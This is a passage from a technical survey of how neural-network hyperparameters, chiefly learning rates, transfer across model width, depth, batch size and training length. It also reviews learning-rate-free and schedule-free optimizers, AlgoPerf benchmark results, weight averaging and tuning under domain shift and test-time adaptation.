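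Results differ on how much the choice of divisor matters. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on models similar to GPT-2, dividing by *L* worked reliably, while Depth-μP and ordinary scaling often didn't. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred with either divisor, and that √*L* gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. Small implementation details might explain the difference. Mlodozeniec's group had to make a minor correction to CompleteP's rule for Adam's *ε* in the embedding layer, because without it the model failed their checks on how its internal signals scale.

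They also added rules for batch size and training length, which μP doesn't cover. For SGD, the common rule raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, but for Adam they raise it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the noise in the gradients is much larger than the signal, Adam's steps resemble random steps of size *η*, and *k* of them move a weight by about *η*√*k*. A batch four times as large gets through the same data in a quarter of the steps, so *η* has to double to keep this distance the same. The weight decay has to double too, because the total decay depends on the number of steps times *η* times the decay strength, and this product stays the same when ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1. In their tests, the best learning rate stayed the same with this adjustment but drifted without it. They expect the rule to fail for very large batches.

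With CompleteP's version of the depth rule, the learning rate for hidden layers becomes

*η*<sub>large</sub> = *η*<sub>small</sub> × (1/*m<sub>N</sub>*) × √(*m<sub>B</sub>*/*m<sub>D</sub>*)

where *m<sub>N</sub>*, *m<sub>B</sub>* and *m<sub>D</sub>* are the increases in width, batch size and amount of data. If a developer makes the network 16 times as wide, the batch four times as large and the dataset 16 times as large, the rate of 0.01 falls to 0.0003125.

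### Training length

With a fixed batch size, longer training usually requires a lower peak learning rate. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) divides the peak rate by the cube root of the increase in training length, so training eight times as long halves the rate. Apte tested this rule at width 256 with runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The rule lowers the rate by a factor of only 1.6 over that fourfold range, so the eightfold case is an extrapolation.

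A larger experiment gave almost the same exponent. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which introduces a set of transfer rules called HyperP, trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens and found that the best learning rate was proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.32. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) checked this rule on other models over a fourfold range of tokens. Using the transferred rate instead of the best one raised the loss by at most 0.005.

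Other work gives steeper rules. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best rate fell as the square root of training length, and *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) reaches the same exponent from optimization theory. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives a power of 3/4 for the case where people tune the momentum as well. For training that is eight times as long, these rules give:

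| Source | Divide the peak rate by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HyperP | 1.9 | one model size, 16-fold range of tokens |
| Apte | 2.0 | one width, fourfold range of steps |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | 2.8 | language models with a cosine schedule |
| *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws* | 4.8 | theory, with momentum also tuned |

The differences grow over longer extrapolations. Apte lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as trained on 32 trillion tokens. If someone tuned such a model's learning rate on 100 billion tokens, the cube-root rule would divide the rate by 6.8 and the square-root rule by 17.9.

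The right exponent may depend on the model and the training method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that an early study, *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), found exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 depending on model size. The schedule also affects how the best learning rate changes with training length. *WSqD* (2026) compared a new schedule with warmup-stable-decay, which keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. As runs grew from 15,000 to 60,000 steps, the best peak rate stayed at 0.0015 with the new schedule but fell with warmup-stable-decay. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) recommends transferring an "effective" learning rate, which also depends on weight decay.

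In Step Law, a widely used set of formulas, the best learning rate rises with the amount of data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tests these formulas on small models. With eight times the data, Step Law multiplies the batch size by 3.3 and the learning rate by 1.9, whereas the cube-root rule for longer training halves the learning rate. The larger batch explains much of this difference. Under the square-root rule for batches, it would raise the learning rate by a factor of 1.8, nearly canceling the halving. But the two rules together still predict a slight fall in the learning rate, while Step Law almost doubles it. A developer should therefore not take the learning rate from one set of rules and the batch size from another.

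### Separate settings for each part of the network

μP already scales the layers differently, so they might also benefit from being tuned separately. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided a language model into 13 types of component and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initialization and Adam's other settings for each type, with some adjustments by depth. At 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training as the separately tuned model to reach the same loss.

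They then transferred these settings, with no further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times as much computation. Training with the separate settings was still about 1.3 times as fast as with the best shared ones, a useful speedup but much smaller than at the original size. The researchers don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or large models benefit less from separate settings.

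Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found almost no benefit from a simpler version. They tuned separate learning rates for four parts of a language model, and after the early part of training, the loss differed by at most 0.01 from that of a model with one shared rate. They tuned far fewer settings, which may explain why their result differed. A difference of 0.01 can still matter. If the loss is about 2.5, it is a 0.4% change, which corresponds to about 8% of the computation by the formula Qiu and colleagues used to compare optimizers.

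### What the theory of transfer proves

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof that, under μP, the best learning rate approaches a fixed, nonzero value as width grows. The proof covers a network of linear layers trained by full-batch gradient descent on a fixed dataset with a squared-error loss. The first and last layers keep their random starting weights. With plain gradient descent, μP doesn't change the hidden layers' learning rate and only makes the output weights smaller.

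The argument is easiest to follow for a single training step. If *L* layers are being trained, the network's output after the step is a polynomial in the learning rate:

*f*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>0</sub> + *φ*<sub>1</sub>*η* + *φ*<sub>2</sub>*η*² + … + *φ<sub>L</sub>η<sup>L</sup>*

As the network gets wider, the starting output *f*<sub>0</sub> and all the coefficients after *φ*<sub>1</sub> approach zero, while *φ*<sub>1</sub> approaches a constant. The output then depends almost linearly on the learning rate *η*, so the loss is close to a parabola in *η* with its minimum at a fixed value.

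For one training example with target *y*, and inputs whose squares average 1, *φ*<sub>1</sub> approaches *Ly* as width grows, where *L* is the number of trained layers. The output reaches the target when the learning rate *η* is 1/*L*, so a network with ten trained layers has a best rate of 0.1 at any large width. This formula depends on depth but not width, which illustrates why depth needs its own rule. At finite width *n*, the gap between the best rate and its limit shrinks as 1/√*n*, so a network four times as wide is typically twice as close. Hayou proves that under ordinary scaling, the best rate goes to zero as width grows.

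A transferred rate is useful only if it gets close to the best one quickly enough. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, use a definition from earlier work that compares two quantities:

- *a*, the difference between the best loss at width *n* and the best loss of an infinitely wide network
- *c*, the extra loss if the infinitely wide network uses the best rate from width *n*

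Transfer is "fast" if *c*/*a* goes to zero as *n* grows, so that the loss added by not retuning becomes negligible compared with the benefit of a wider network. Near the best rate, the added loss grows roughly as the square of the error in the rate, so an error of about 1/√*n* adds only about 1/*n* to the loss. In the paper's linear network, which has one trained layer, *a* typically shrinks more slowly, as 1/√*n*, so transfer is fast for any fixed number of steps.

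If the number of steps *T* grows with the width *n*, they prove under further assumptions that *c*/*a* is proportional to *T*/√*n*. Transfer is then fast as long as *T* grows more slowly than √*n*. Real training is far outside this range, since √*n* is only 64 at width 4,096 and language models train for many thousands of steps. Transfer might still be fast in real training, but the proof doesn't cover it.

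They also give a case where transfer isn't fast even for a fixed number of steps. If the loss has the same curvature in every direction that affects the training data, *a* and *c* shrink at the same rate. But both shrink as *n*<sup>−*T*</sup>, so after more than a few steps the extra loss would be tiny anyway.

### Large learning rates under ordinary scaling

People have trained large networks successfully without μP, often with a higher learning rate than the theory seems to allow. With the usual initialization and one rate for all layers, theory predicts instability unless the rate falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the network's width. Haas and colleagues found that the best rate often falls only as about 1/√*n*. In the earlier example, the rate at width 4,096 would then be 0.0025 instead of 0.000625.

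They explain this by the loss function. A rate that falls more slowly than 1/*n* makes the output logits grow with width. With a squared-error loss, larger logits produce larger gradients, which make the logits grow further until training diverges. The usual classification loss first turns the logits into probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the gradients stay limited. For SGD with a learning rate proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, they prove that this loss has three ranges:

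| *α* | What happens as width grows |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | logits and hidden layers stay stable |
| from ½ up to 1 | logits grow, but the loss and hidden layers stay stable |
| less than ½ | training diverges |

At *α* = ½, the hidden layers learn equally well at every width, so ordinary scaling can work for large networks. Hayou's proof that the best learning rate goes to zero as width grows doesn't contradict this, because it uses a squared-error loss and a different measure of success would apply to classification. But even if the best learning rate drifts slowly, people still have to retune or predict it for each new size.

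### Extrapolating from small runs

Instead of using μP, developers can measure how the best learning rate drifts. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates, for about 120 billion tokens each, and fitted

*η*\* = 38.4588 *N*<sup>−0.2219</sup> *D*<sup>−0.3509</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The exponent for data is close to the one in the cube-root rule. Their models grew in width and depth together, so the number of parameters rose roughly as the cube of the width. The best rate therefore fell as about the 0.67 power of width, between the 0.5 that Haas and colleagues often saw and the 1 that μP uses for hidden layers.

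The group compared this formula with μP on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 4 and 12 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The extrapolated rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% on the knowledge test MMLU with the extrapolated rate and 42.23% with μP. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.81% and 40.58%.

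Query-key normalization may have reduced the need for μP. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention logits of an ordinary network grew with width, as the original work on μP had described, but only when they removed the normalization. This agrees with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that normalization lets larger models train at high learning rates.

However, a poor adjustment for training length, rather than μP's width rule, could account for some or all of μP's disadvantage in this comparison. The μP runs also used the training-length rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who had tested it only with a cosine learning-rate schedule and warned that it might not hold for others. Zhou's group instead kept the learning rate constant for the first 500 billion tokens.

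Extrapolation can also take a lot of computation. If the group tried all seven of its learning rates at all four model sizes, the search took 28 runs. Estimated as parameters times tokens, those runs together used about nine-tenths as much computation as training the 12-billion-parameter model. The formula saves computation mainly if people use it for much larger models or for many models of the same kind.

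### Savings and failures in practice

Transfer can save far more computation when the small model is very small. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on training a video model, reports that learning rates tuned at 30 million parameters needed only minimal adjustment at 1 billion. Rates from runs of 1,000 steps also worked for 100,000 steps after a square-root adjustment. At the same batch size, a 1,000-step trial of the 30-million-parameter model takes about 1/3,300 of the computation of a 100,000-step run at 1 billion, so even hundreds of trials would take much less computation than that one run.

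Better transfer rules can also make the final run more efficient. In the HyperP experiments, the researchers tuned one learning rate on the 208-million-parameter model and used it, with the scaling rules, for every larger model. The largest runs were 1.58 times as efficient as a strong Muon baseline with its own transfer rules. HyperP also holds the size of each weight matrix constant, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of learning rate alone.

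A transferred learning rate can fail when the dataset changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a learning rate for a small image network on CIFAR, then used μP to transfer it to a larger network trained on ImageNet. The larger network underfitted, with lower training accuracy than the same network without μP, and its test accuracy stalled midway through training. The researchers suspect that the steps were too large for the deepest part of the network, because their version of μP did not correct for depth. They also acknowledge that μP was not meant for this use, since the original method tunes the small network on the same data as the large one.

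## Can training be made less sensitive to its settings?

Yes, but no method tested so far trains every kind of network well with one fixed set of hyperparameters. People use "less sensitive" to describe three different aims. The first is to widen the range of settings that work, as query-key normalization and warmup do for the learning rate. The second is to keep the best setting predictable, as μP does when a network gets wider. The third and most ambitious is to remove the setting by having the training algorithm determine its value.

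### Training without a learning rate

Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl, the best weights lie at a distance *D* from the starting weights, and no gradient is longer than *G*. For *K* steps of gradient descent, the constant learning rate with the best theoretical guarantee is then

*D* / (*G*√*K*)

An algorithm can measure the gradients as it goes, but nobody knows *D* in advance. Several learning-rate-free optimizers estimate it during training. The simplest is DoG, short for "distance over gradients", which Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, use in place of a tuned learning rate for SGD:

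1. Save the starting weights and take a first step of a tiny fixed length, *r*.
2. At each later step, compute the gradient and add its squared length to a running total.
3. Find the largest distance from the starting weights that training has reached so far.
4. Divide this distance by the square root of the running total, and use the result as the learning rate for the step.
5. Keep a running average of the weights, and return the average at the end.

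In a simple example, a single weight starts at 0, its best value is 10, and its gradient always has size 1. If *r* is 0.01, the steps after the first are about 0.007, 0.010 and 0.013. They keep growing as the weight moves farther from 0, and it passes 10 on the 28th step. If *r* is 100 times smaller, the weight gets there on the 60th step. A bad guess for *r* therefore adds a few dozen steps, whereas a learning rate 100 times too small would make ordinary training take 100 times as long.

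Ivgi and colleagues tested DoG mostly on fine-tuning. It roughly matched well-tuned SGD on 79 of 80 combinations of model and task, though tuned Adam was often better. The averaging in the last step can be essential. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from scratch, DoG reached 96.4% accuracy with averaging and 85.2% without it. The first step also needs some care. They had to reduce *r* for language models after some runs diverged, but too small a value lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on one dataset.

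Multiplying DoG's learning rate by a constant near 1 worked for all the models tested, but the useful range was only about 0.5 to 1.5, and larger values often made training diverge. DoG therefore makes the best learning rate more predictable without widening the range of good ones.

### Training without a schedule

DoG replaces the overall learning rate. Schedule-free training, introduced in 2024, replaces the planned decrease in the rate. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, describes it with two sets of weights: *z*, which takes the training steps, and *x*, the running average of every *z* so far. Each step goes as follows:

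1. Mix the two sets: *y* = 0.1*z* + 0.9*x*.
2. Compute the gradient at *y*.
3. Use this gradient to move *z*, at a constant learning rate.
4. Update the average: *x* ← (1 − 1/*t*)*x* + *z*/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far.

The finished network uses the average, *x*. After 1,000 steps, a new *z* moves *x* by only a thousandth of the distance between them, so *x* settles even though *z* is still taking large steps. According to *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), this has the same effect as a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/*t*.

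With a cosine schedule, people have to decide how long to train before they start. With schedule-free training, they can stop at any time and have a usable network, but they still have to choose the constant learning rate and a warmup. The mixing in step 1 is essential, since averaging without it works very poorly. The theory is less settled than the practice, because for a long time convergence guarantees covered only bowl-shaped losses, as *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) points out.

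### The 2025 test on AlgoPerf

Inventors of learning-rate-free methods had reported good results, but *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) noted that nobody had compared the methods broadly. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) compared them on eight workloads from the AlgoPerf benchmark, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and ad-click prediction. Each workload has a target for validation performance and a limit on training steps. Every algorithm had to use the same configuration for all eight.

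The baselines were AdamW and NadamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum. The researchers had searched for a single configuration of each baseline that worked well across the workloads. They first ran the learning-rate-free methods with the default settings from each method's paper or software. None beat NadamW on any workload, and only one reached a target, on a single workload. On the translation workload, the model trained with NadamW scored 30.07 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the model trained with Prodigy, a learning-rate-free version of Adam, scored 0.57.

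This first comparison says more about the published defaults than about the idea of removing the learning rate. The baselines had a decaying schedule and tuned weight decay, and the other methods had neither. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore gave the learning-rate-free methods a schedule and searched for better defaults, trying 200 configurations of warmup, weight decay, momentum and other settings. In the first round, DoG still reached no targets. Only Prodigy and Mechanic, which adjusts the step size of another optimizer, had any configuration that reached more than two. After a fuller search over three training lengths, the best version of each algorithm did as follows:

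| Algorithm | Targets reached, of 8 | AlgoPerf score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4 | 0.498 |
| NadamW | 5 | 0.480 |
| Prodigy | 5 | 0.477 |
| Mechanic | 4 | 0.469 |

An algorithm that was fastest on every workload would score 1. The score depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison, and the small differences here mean little. When the researchers added one more algorithm, Prodigy moved just ahead of NadamW, 0.443 to 0.442.

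All four algorithms had the same number of trials, and Prodigy and Mechanic had one fewer hyperparameter to search. If removing the learning rate made tuning much easier, they should have done better than the other two. One reason they didn't may be that they still needed a schedule, which requires choosing a training length. Prodigy's best score was 0.477 when the schedule covered 66% of the permitted steps and 0.245 when it covered 33%.

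The added algorithm was a schedule-free version of Adam that had won an earlier AlgoPerf competition. It reached seven of the eight targets and scored 0.860, so removing the schedule may help more than removing the learning rate. The comparison is approximate because Kasimbeg and colleagues took the schedule-free algorithm's times from the competition, which used different hardware.

### AlgoPerf in 2026

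Schedule-free training still leads, but by a smaller margin. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* compares 13 entries on nine workloads, which now include a language model. An improved schedule-free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568. It reached the target on six workloads, but not on the language model or either image classifier. None of the entries was a learning-rate-free method, so the 2025 test remains the best evidence on those methods.

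Second place, with 0.519 and also six targets, went to an entry meant to test AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its developers had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000. The entry was therefore practically a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came 12th.

No entry reached the 77.4% accuracy target for ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues had passed it in 100 epochs with a recipe made for that network, although they could also change how the training images were altered. The difficulty is that the workloads need different settings. In a separate experiment with 100 configurations of NadamW, the best learning rates for the two speech recognizers hardly overlapped.

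The ranking also depends on how strict the targets are. With every target 10% easier, a different software version of the same schedule-free method came first, the original winner fell to third, and the true AdEMAMix entry rose from 12th to second.

### Averaging several runs

Another way to depend less on one configuration is to combine the networks from several. An ensemble runs them all and averages their outputs, so ten networks take ten times as much computation to use. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the weights instead, which produces a single network that costs no more to run than any of the originals. Their main method, the greedy soup, works like this:

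1. Fine-tune the same pretrained network with many different configurations.
2. Sort the results by validation accuracy and start with the best.
3. Add the next network to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

Averaging weights can fail badly when the networks have found different solutions. In the earlier example, where two weights must multiply to 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their average is (0, 0), which gives 0. An ensemble of the two would still output 1. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually stay in the same low-loss region, or basin, where averages work well, though high learning rates can carry them out of it. Sharing only a random starting point isn't enough. Earlier research found that averaging two ImageNet networks trained from the same random weights, but on differently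 ordered data, gave accuracy no better than chance.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, with 72 random configurations. They tested the results on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches:

| | ImageNet | Average of shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best network | 79.89% | 43.87% |
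| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 networks) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The two best single networks were only half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted data, so ImageNet score is an unreliable way to choose between them. The greedy soup beat both networks on ImageNet and on the shifted data. Its advantage was larger on the shifted data, where it matched the ensemble while needing a fraction of the compute to run.

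The gains are sometimes smaller. With a much bigger network and 58 configurations, the soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and average accuracy on the shifted datasets from 84.38% to 85.02%. On eight text classification tests, most gains were below one point, and two were zero. Unlike ensembles, soups don't make a network's confidence match its accuracy better.

Neither method reduces the computation needed for the search, because all the networks still have to be trained. The greedy soup left out 67 of the 72 networks. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same waste in ensembles, where some trained members may get little or no weight. Averaging is most useful to people who have already run a hyperparameter search and would otherwise discard all but one of the networks.

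### Is a less sensitive method better?

Not necessarily. A method that performs equally badly at every setting has no sensitivity at all, and in reinforcement learning, Adkins and colleagues found no form of normalization that both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* has a good test case in DiLoCo, which takes 50 to 150 AdamW steps and then treats the total movement as a single gradient for a second optimizer. The researchers ran 100 random configurations of four optimizers on all nine workloads. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, and counted a configuration as a failure if its average was 0.2 or less:

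| | DiLoCo | NadamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations that failed | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Best single configuration for all workloads | 0.786 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Best configuration for each workload | 1.279 | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Highest learning rate tried, divided by lowest | 3.3 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

DiLoCo almost never failed, but it came last on the leaderboard and reached only two targets. Using one configuration everywhere cut Muon's speed by more than half and DiLoCo's by only 39%. Muon's shared configuration was still faster than DiLoCo's, so Muon was the better choice even without separate tuning, despite being more sensitive.

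The last row gives reason to doubt DiLoCo's robustness too. Failure rates rise with the width of the learning-rate range, and DiLoCo's range was so narrow that it may have contained few bad values. The researchers found that DiLoCo gave the best expected result when at most five configurations can be tried, but this advantage also depends on already knowing the narrow range.

A fix can also bring new hyperparameters with it. The original schedule-free method fell behind AdamW with very large batches, so Defazio restored the momentum that the 2024 version had left out. The new version, ScheduleFree+, also sets its own learning rate with a variant of the Polyak step size:

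(*f* − *f*\*) / ‖*g*‖²

where *f* is the current loss, *f*\* the lowest possible loss and ‖*g*‖ the length of the gradient. For the parabola ½*λw*², this gives 1/(2*λ*), a quarter of the stability limit, without anyone having to measure the curvature *λ*.

ScheduleFree+ works well for long training runs. On a 120-million-parameter language model with about 1,000 training tokens per parameter, it needed 31% less training to match AdamW with a tuned learning rate and a linear schedule. At 20 tokens per parameter, it did slightly worse than AdamW on the larger models.

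However, the published algorithm has 12 inputs, including a second warmup for the averaging and a gradual change in how *y* mixes *x* and *z*. In the long runs, that change was spread over all of training, so the training length again had to be chosen in advance, although ScheduleFree+ beat the schedules even without this change. The extra inputs would matter little if the same values worked for every model, but the weight decay in these experiments was 5 for the 120-million-parameter model, 20 at 500 million and 50 at 2 billion. Someone training a model of a new size may therefore have to search for the weight decay, even though they no longer have to search for the learning rate.

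## How should settings be chosen when deployment data will differ from the training data?

The best guide is a small labeled sample of deployment data, because tuning needs validation data that resemble what the network will see in use. Such data are usually unavailable at tuning time. Developers can instead hold out a whole source of training data, such as one hospital, and choose the settings that work best there. Rules that need no labels from the new data sometimes work just as well, but they can also pick settings that ruin the network's performance.

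### Three ways to validate

Suppose a team trains a tumor detector on tissue images from hospitals A, B and C, and a fourth hospital, D, will use it. The team has to choose between weak and strong weight decay. These are invented accuracies:

| Tested on | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from A, B and C | 96% | 94% |
| A, after training on B and C | 90% | 88% |
| B, after training on A and C | 84% | 86% |
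| C, after training on A and B | 69% | 84% |
| D, after training on A, B and C | 78% | 84% |

The team can't see the last row in advance. If it validates on held-back images from the training hospitals, it picks weak weight decay and loses six points at D. If it holds out one hospital at a time, weak weight decay averages 81% and strong averages 86%, so it picks strong. But that choice depends entirely on hospital C, since the two settings have the same average over A and B. With so few hospitals, one unusual hospital can decide the result. Holding out hospitals also takes three training runs per configuration, plus a final run on all the data.

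The team could instead label some images from D. Suppose that on 10% of D's images only the strongly regularized network is right, and on 4% only the other network is. The strongly regularized network would then score higher on a sample of 100 labeled images about 95% of the time, and on a sample of 20 about 77% of the time.

### DomainBed

A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a style of picture. Domain generalization means training on several domains to do well on a new one. Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for this when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that many papers didn't explain how the researchers had chosen their hyperparameters. Some might have chosen them using the test domain, which would make their results meaningless as a forecast of performance on a new domain.

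DomainBed is a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods. One method is plain training, which minimizes the average loss across all the training domains. The others include CORAL, which makes the average and covariance of a network's internal features match across domains, and IRM, which is designed to learn features that let the same final layer work best in every domain.

For each method and test domain, the researchers drew 20 random configurations. They then chose among these by three rules: accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, average accuracy on held-out training domains, and accuracy on held-back data from the test domain itself. The last rule isn't available in real use, but it indicates how much better selection could help. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, seeds and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks.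 These are average accuracies on the test domains for five of the methods:

| Method | Held-back training data | Held-out domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup across domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD (also matches features) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any rule for choosing settings. Plain training also beat the best earlier published averages on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning.

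The rule for choosing settings can change whether a method appears to beat plain training. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between color and label changes from domain to domain, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5% when the researchers chose settings on the test domain. When they chose settings on held-back training data, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. A paper that tuned on the test domain would have reported a gain of nearly 12 points that practitioners could not get without data from that domain.

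With plain training, holding out domains did 3.2 points worse on average than using held-back training data. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where it was 17.8 points, and the average gap on the other six datasets is about 0.8 points. DomainBed therefore doesn't give a strong reason to avoid holding out domains when the new data are ordinary photographs.

Better selection would help more on some datasets than others. On Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife camera photos from different places, choosing settings on the test domain raised the accuracy of plain training from 47.2% to 52.7%. It brought no gain on Office-Home, which contains images in four styles.

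In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat the main conclusion that no algorithm for this problem has shown a significant improvement over plain training, but part of their evidence is DomainBed itself.

### The case for holding out whole domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that holding out domains is the right rule after all. They prove a limit on the average error in new domains, for a network trained on *n* domains with *m* examples each. With probability at least 1 − 2*δ*, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

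training error + 2*R*(*mn*) + 2*R*(*n*) + 3√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*mn*)) + 3√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*))

Here *R* measures the flexibility of the family of models by how well it could fit random labels. Collecting more images from the same hospitals shrinks only the terms that contain *mn*. The terms that contain only *n* shrink only with more hospitals, so a flexible model can overfit to the hospitals even with plenty of images. The best model for a new domain should therefore be less flexible, and so more strongly regularized, than the best model for the training domains.

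The bound supports the direction of this argument but can't predict an actual error rate. With three domains and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 2.6, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 2,000 domains.

The experiments are more persuasive. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, mostly on features from a fixed pretrained network, so that they only had to tune regularization strength and could search it thoroughly. They compared the two validation rules in 11 combinations of dataset and features. Holding out domains selected stronger regularization every time. Its accuracy was higher in eight cases and at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The largest gain was on Terra Incognita, from 38.8% to 45.4%.

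They attribute DomainBed's opposite result to its search of only 20 trials, which is few for a deep network with several interacting hyperparameters. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the comparison with thoroughly tuned deep networks. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on a third, different dataset predicted accuracy on new data better than ordinary validation did, which also favors holding out domains. I would use held-back training data to eliminate poor configurations, because it takes little compute and is less noisy, and held-out domains to choose among the rest.

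### Networks that adapt to unlabeled data

A deployed network can also go on changing. In test-time adaptation, it updates some of its weights using the new inputs, without knowing their labels. One common method lowers the entropy of its predictions,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* log *p<sub>c</sub>*

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability it gives to category *c*. Entropy is low when a prediction is confident. With two categories, probabilities of 70% and 30% have an entropy of 0.61, and 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Each step of gradient descent makes the network more confident in the answers it already favors. This helps if most of those answers are right, because the features behind them also affect the uncertain cases.

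Another method, pseudo-labeling, treats the network's top prediction as the correct label and trains on it. Some of these labels are wrong, and a few of them can badly distort training because the usual loss, −log *p*, has no upper limit. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) replaces this loss with (1 − *p<sup>q</sup>*)/*q*, where *q* is between 0 and 1. With *q* = 1, a wrong label can add at most 1 to the loss.

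They tuned the hyperparameters on four kinds of image corruption and tested on 15 others from ImageNet-C. In most experiments they changed only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers. ResNet-50's error, measured relative to that of the older network AlexNet, fell from 76.7% to 50.5%. A much larger and more robust network improved from 28.3% to 22.0%. The same settings also worked on a rather different shift, artistic renderings of objects, where they lowered ResNet-50's ordinary error from 63.8% to 54.1%.

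Adaptation can't help a network that is nearly always wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photos that ResNet-50 misclassifies, so all of the network's pseudo-labels were wrong at the start. Adapting raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, which is about the level of guessing.

### How test labels flatter adaptation

Most papers on test-time adaptation list their final hyperparameters without explaining how they chose them, according to Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. They compared seven methods on five datasets, choosing settings with and without test labels. Most methods had eight configurations of learning rate and momentum, and two had eight more with other settings. These are accuracies on ImageNet-C, where the network scored 17.97% without adaptation:

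| How settings were chosen | TENT | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.37% | 35.98% | 33.29% | 25.01% |
| 100 test labels | 30.29% | 32.25% | 31.81% | 23.59% |
| Accuracy on original data | 27.98% | 28.87% | 33.29% | 24.17% |
| Accuracy on another shifted dataset | 31.08% | 14.60% | 31.81% | 23.93% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.52% | 1.96% | 33.29% | 22.55% |

Choosing hyperparameters with test labels favors methods that have more of them to tune. TENT and EATA both minimize entropy, but EATA also skips unreliable and redundant images and limits changes to important weights, which gives it more hyperparameters. When all the test labels were used, EATA ranked first on this dataset and second on average across the five. Without labels, TENT outranked EATA on average under four of the five selection rules, although TENT ranked only sixth with test labels.

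Choosing settings by lowest entropy failed for TENT and EATA because a network can reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every image with complete confidence. The training objective already pushes toward this failure, so a selection rule based on the same quantity can't be used to detect it. MEMO avoids the problem by returning to the original weights after every image. It ranked fourth when settings were chosen with test labels and first or second under every label-free rule, but it is about ten times slower than the other methods.

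Adaptation sometimes made results worse, even with perfect tuning. On DomainNet-126, a dataset of objects in four visual styles, the unadapted network scored 54.71%, while TENT's best configuration scored 52.24% and EATA's scored 54.44%.
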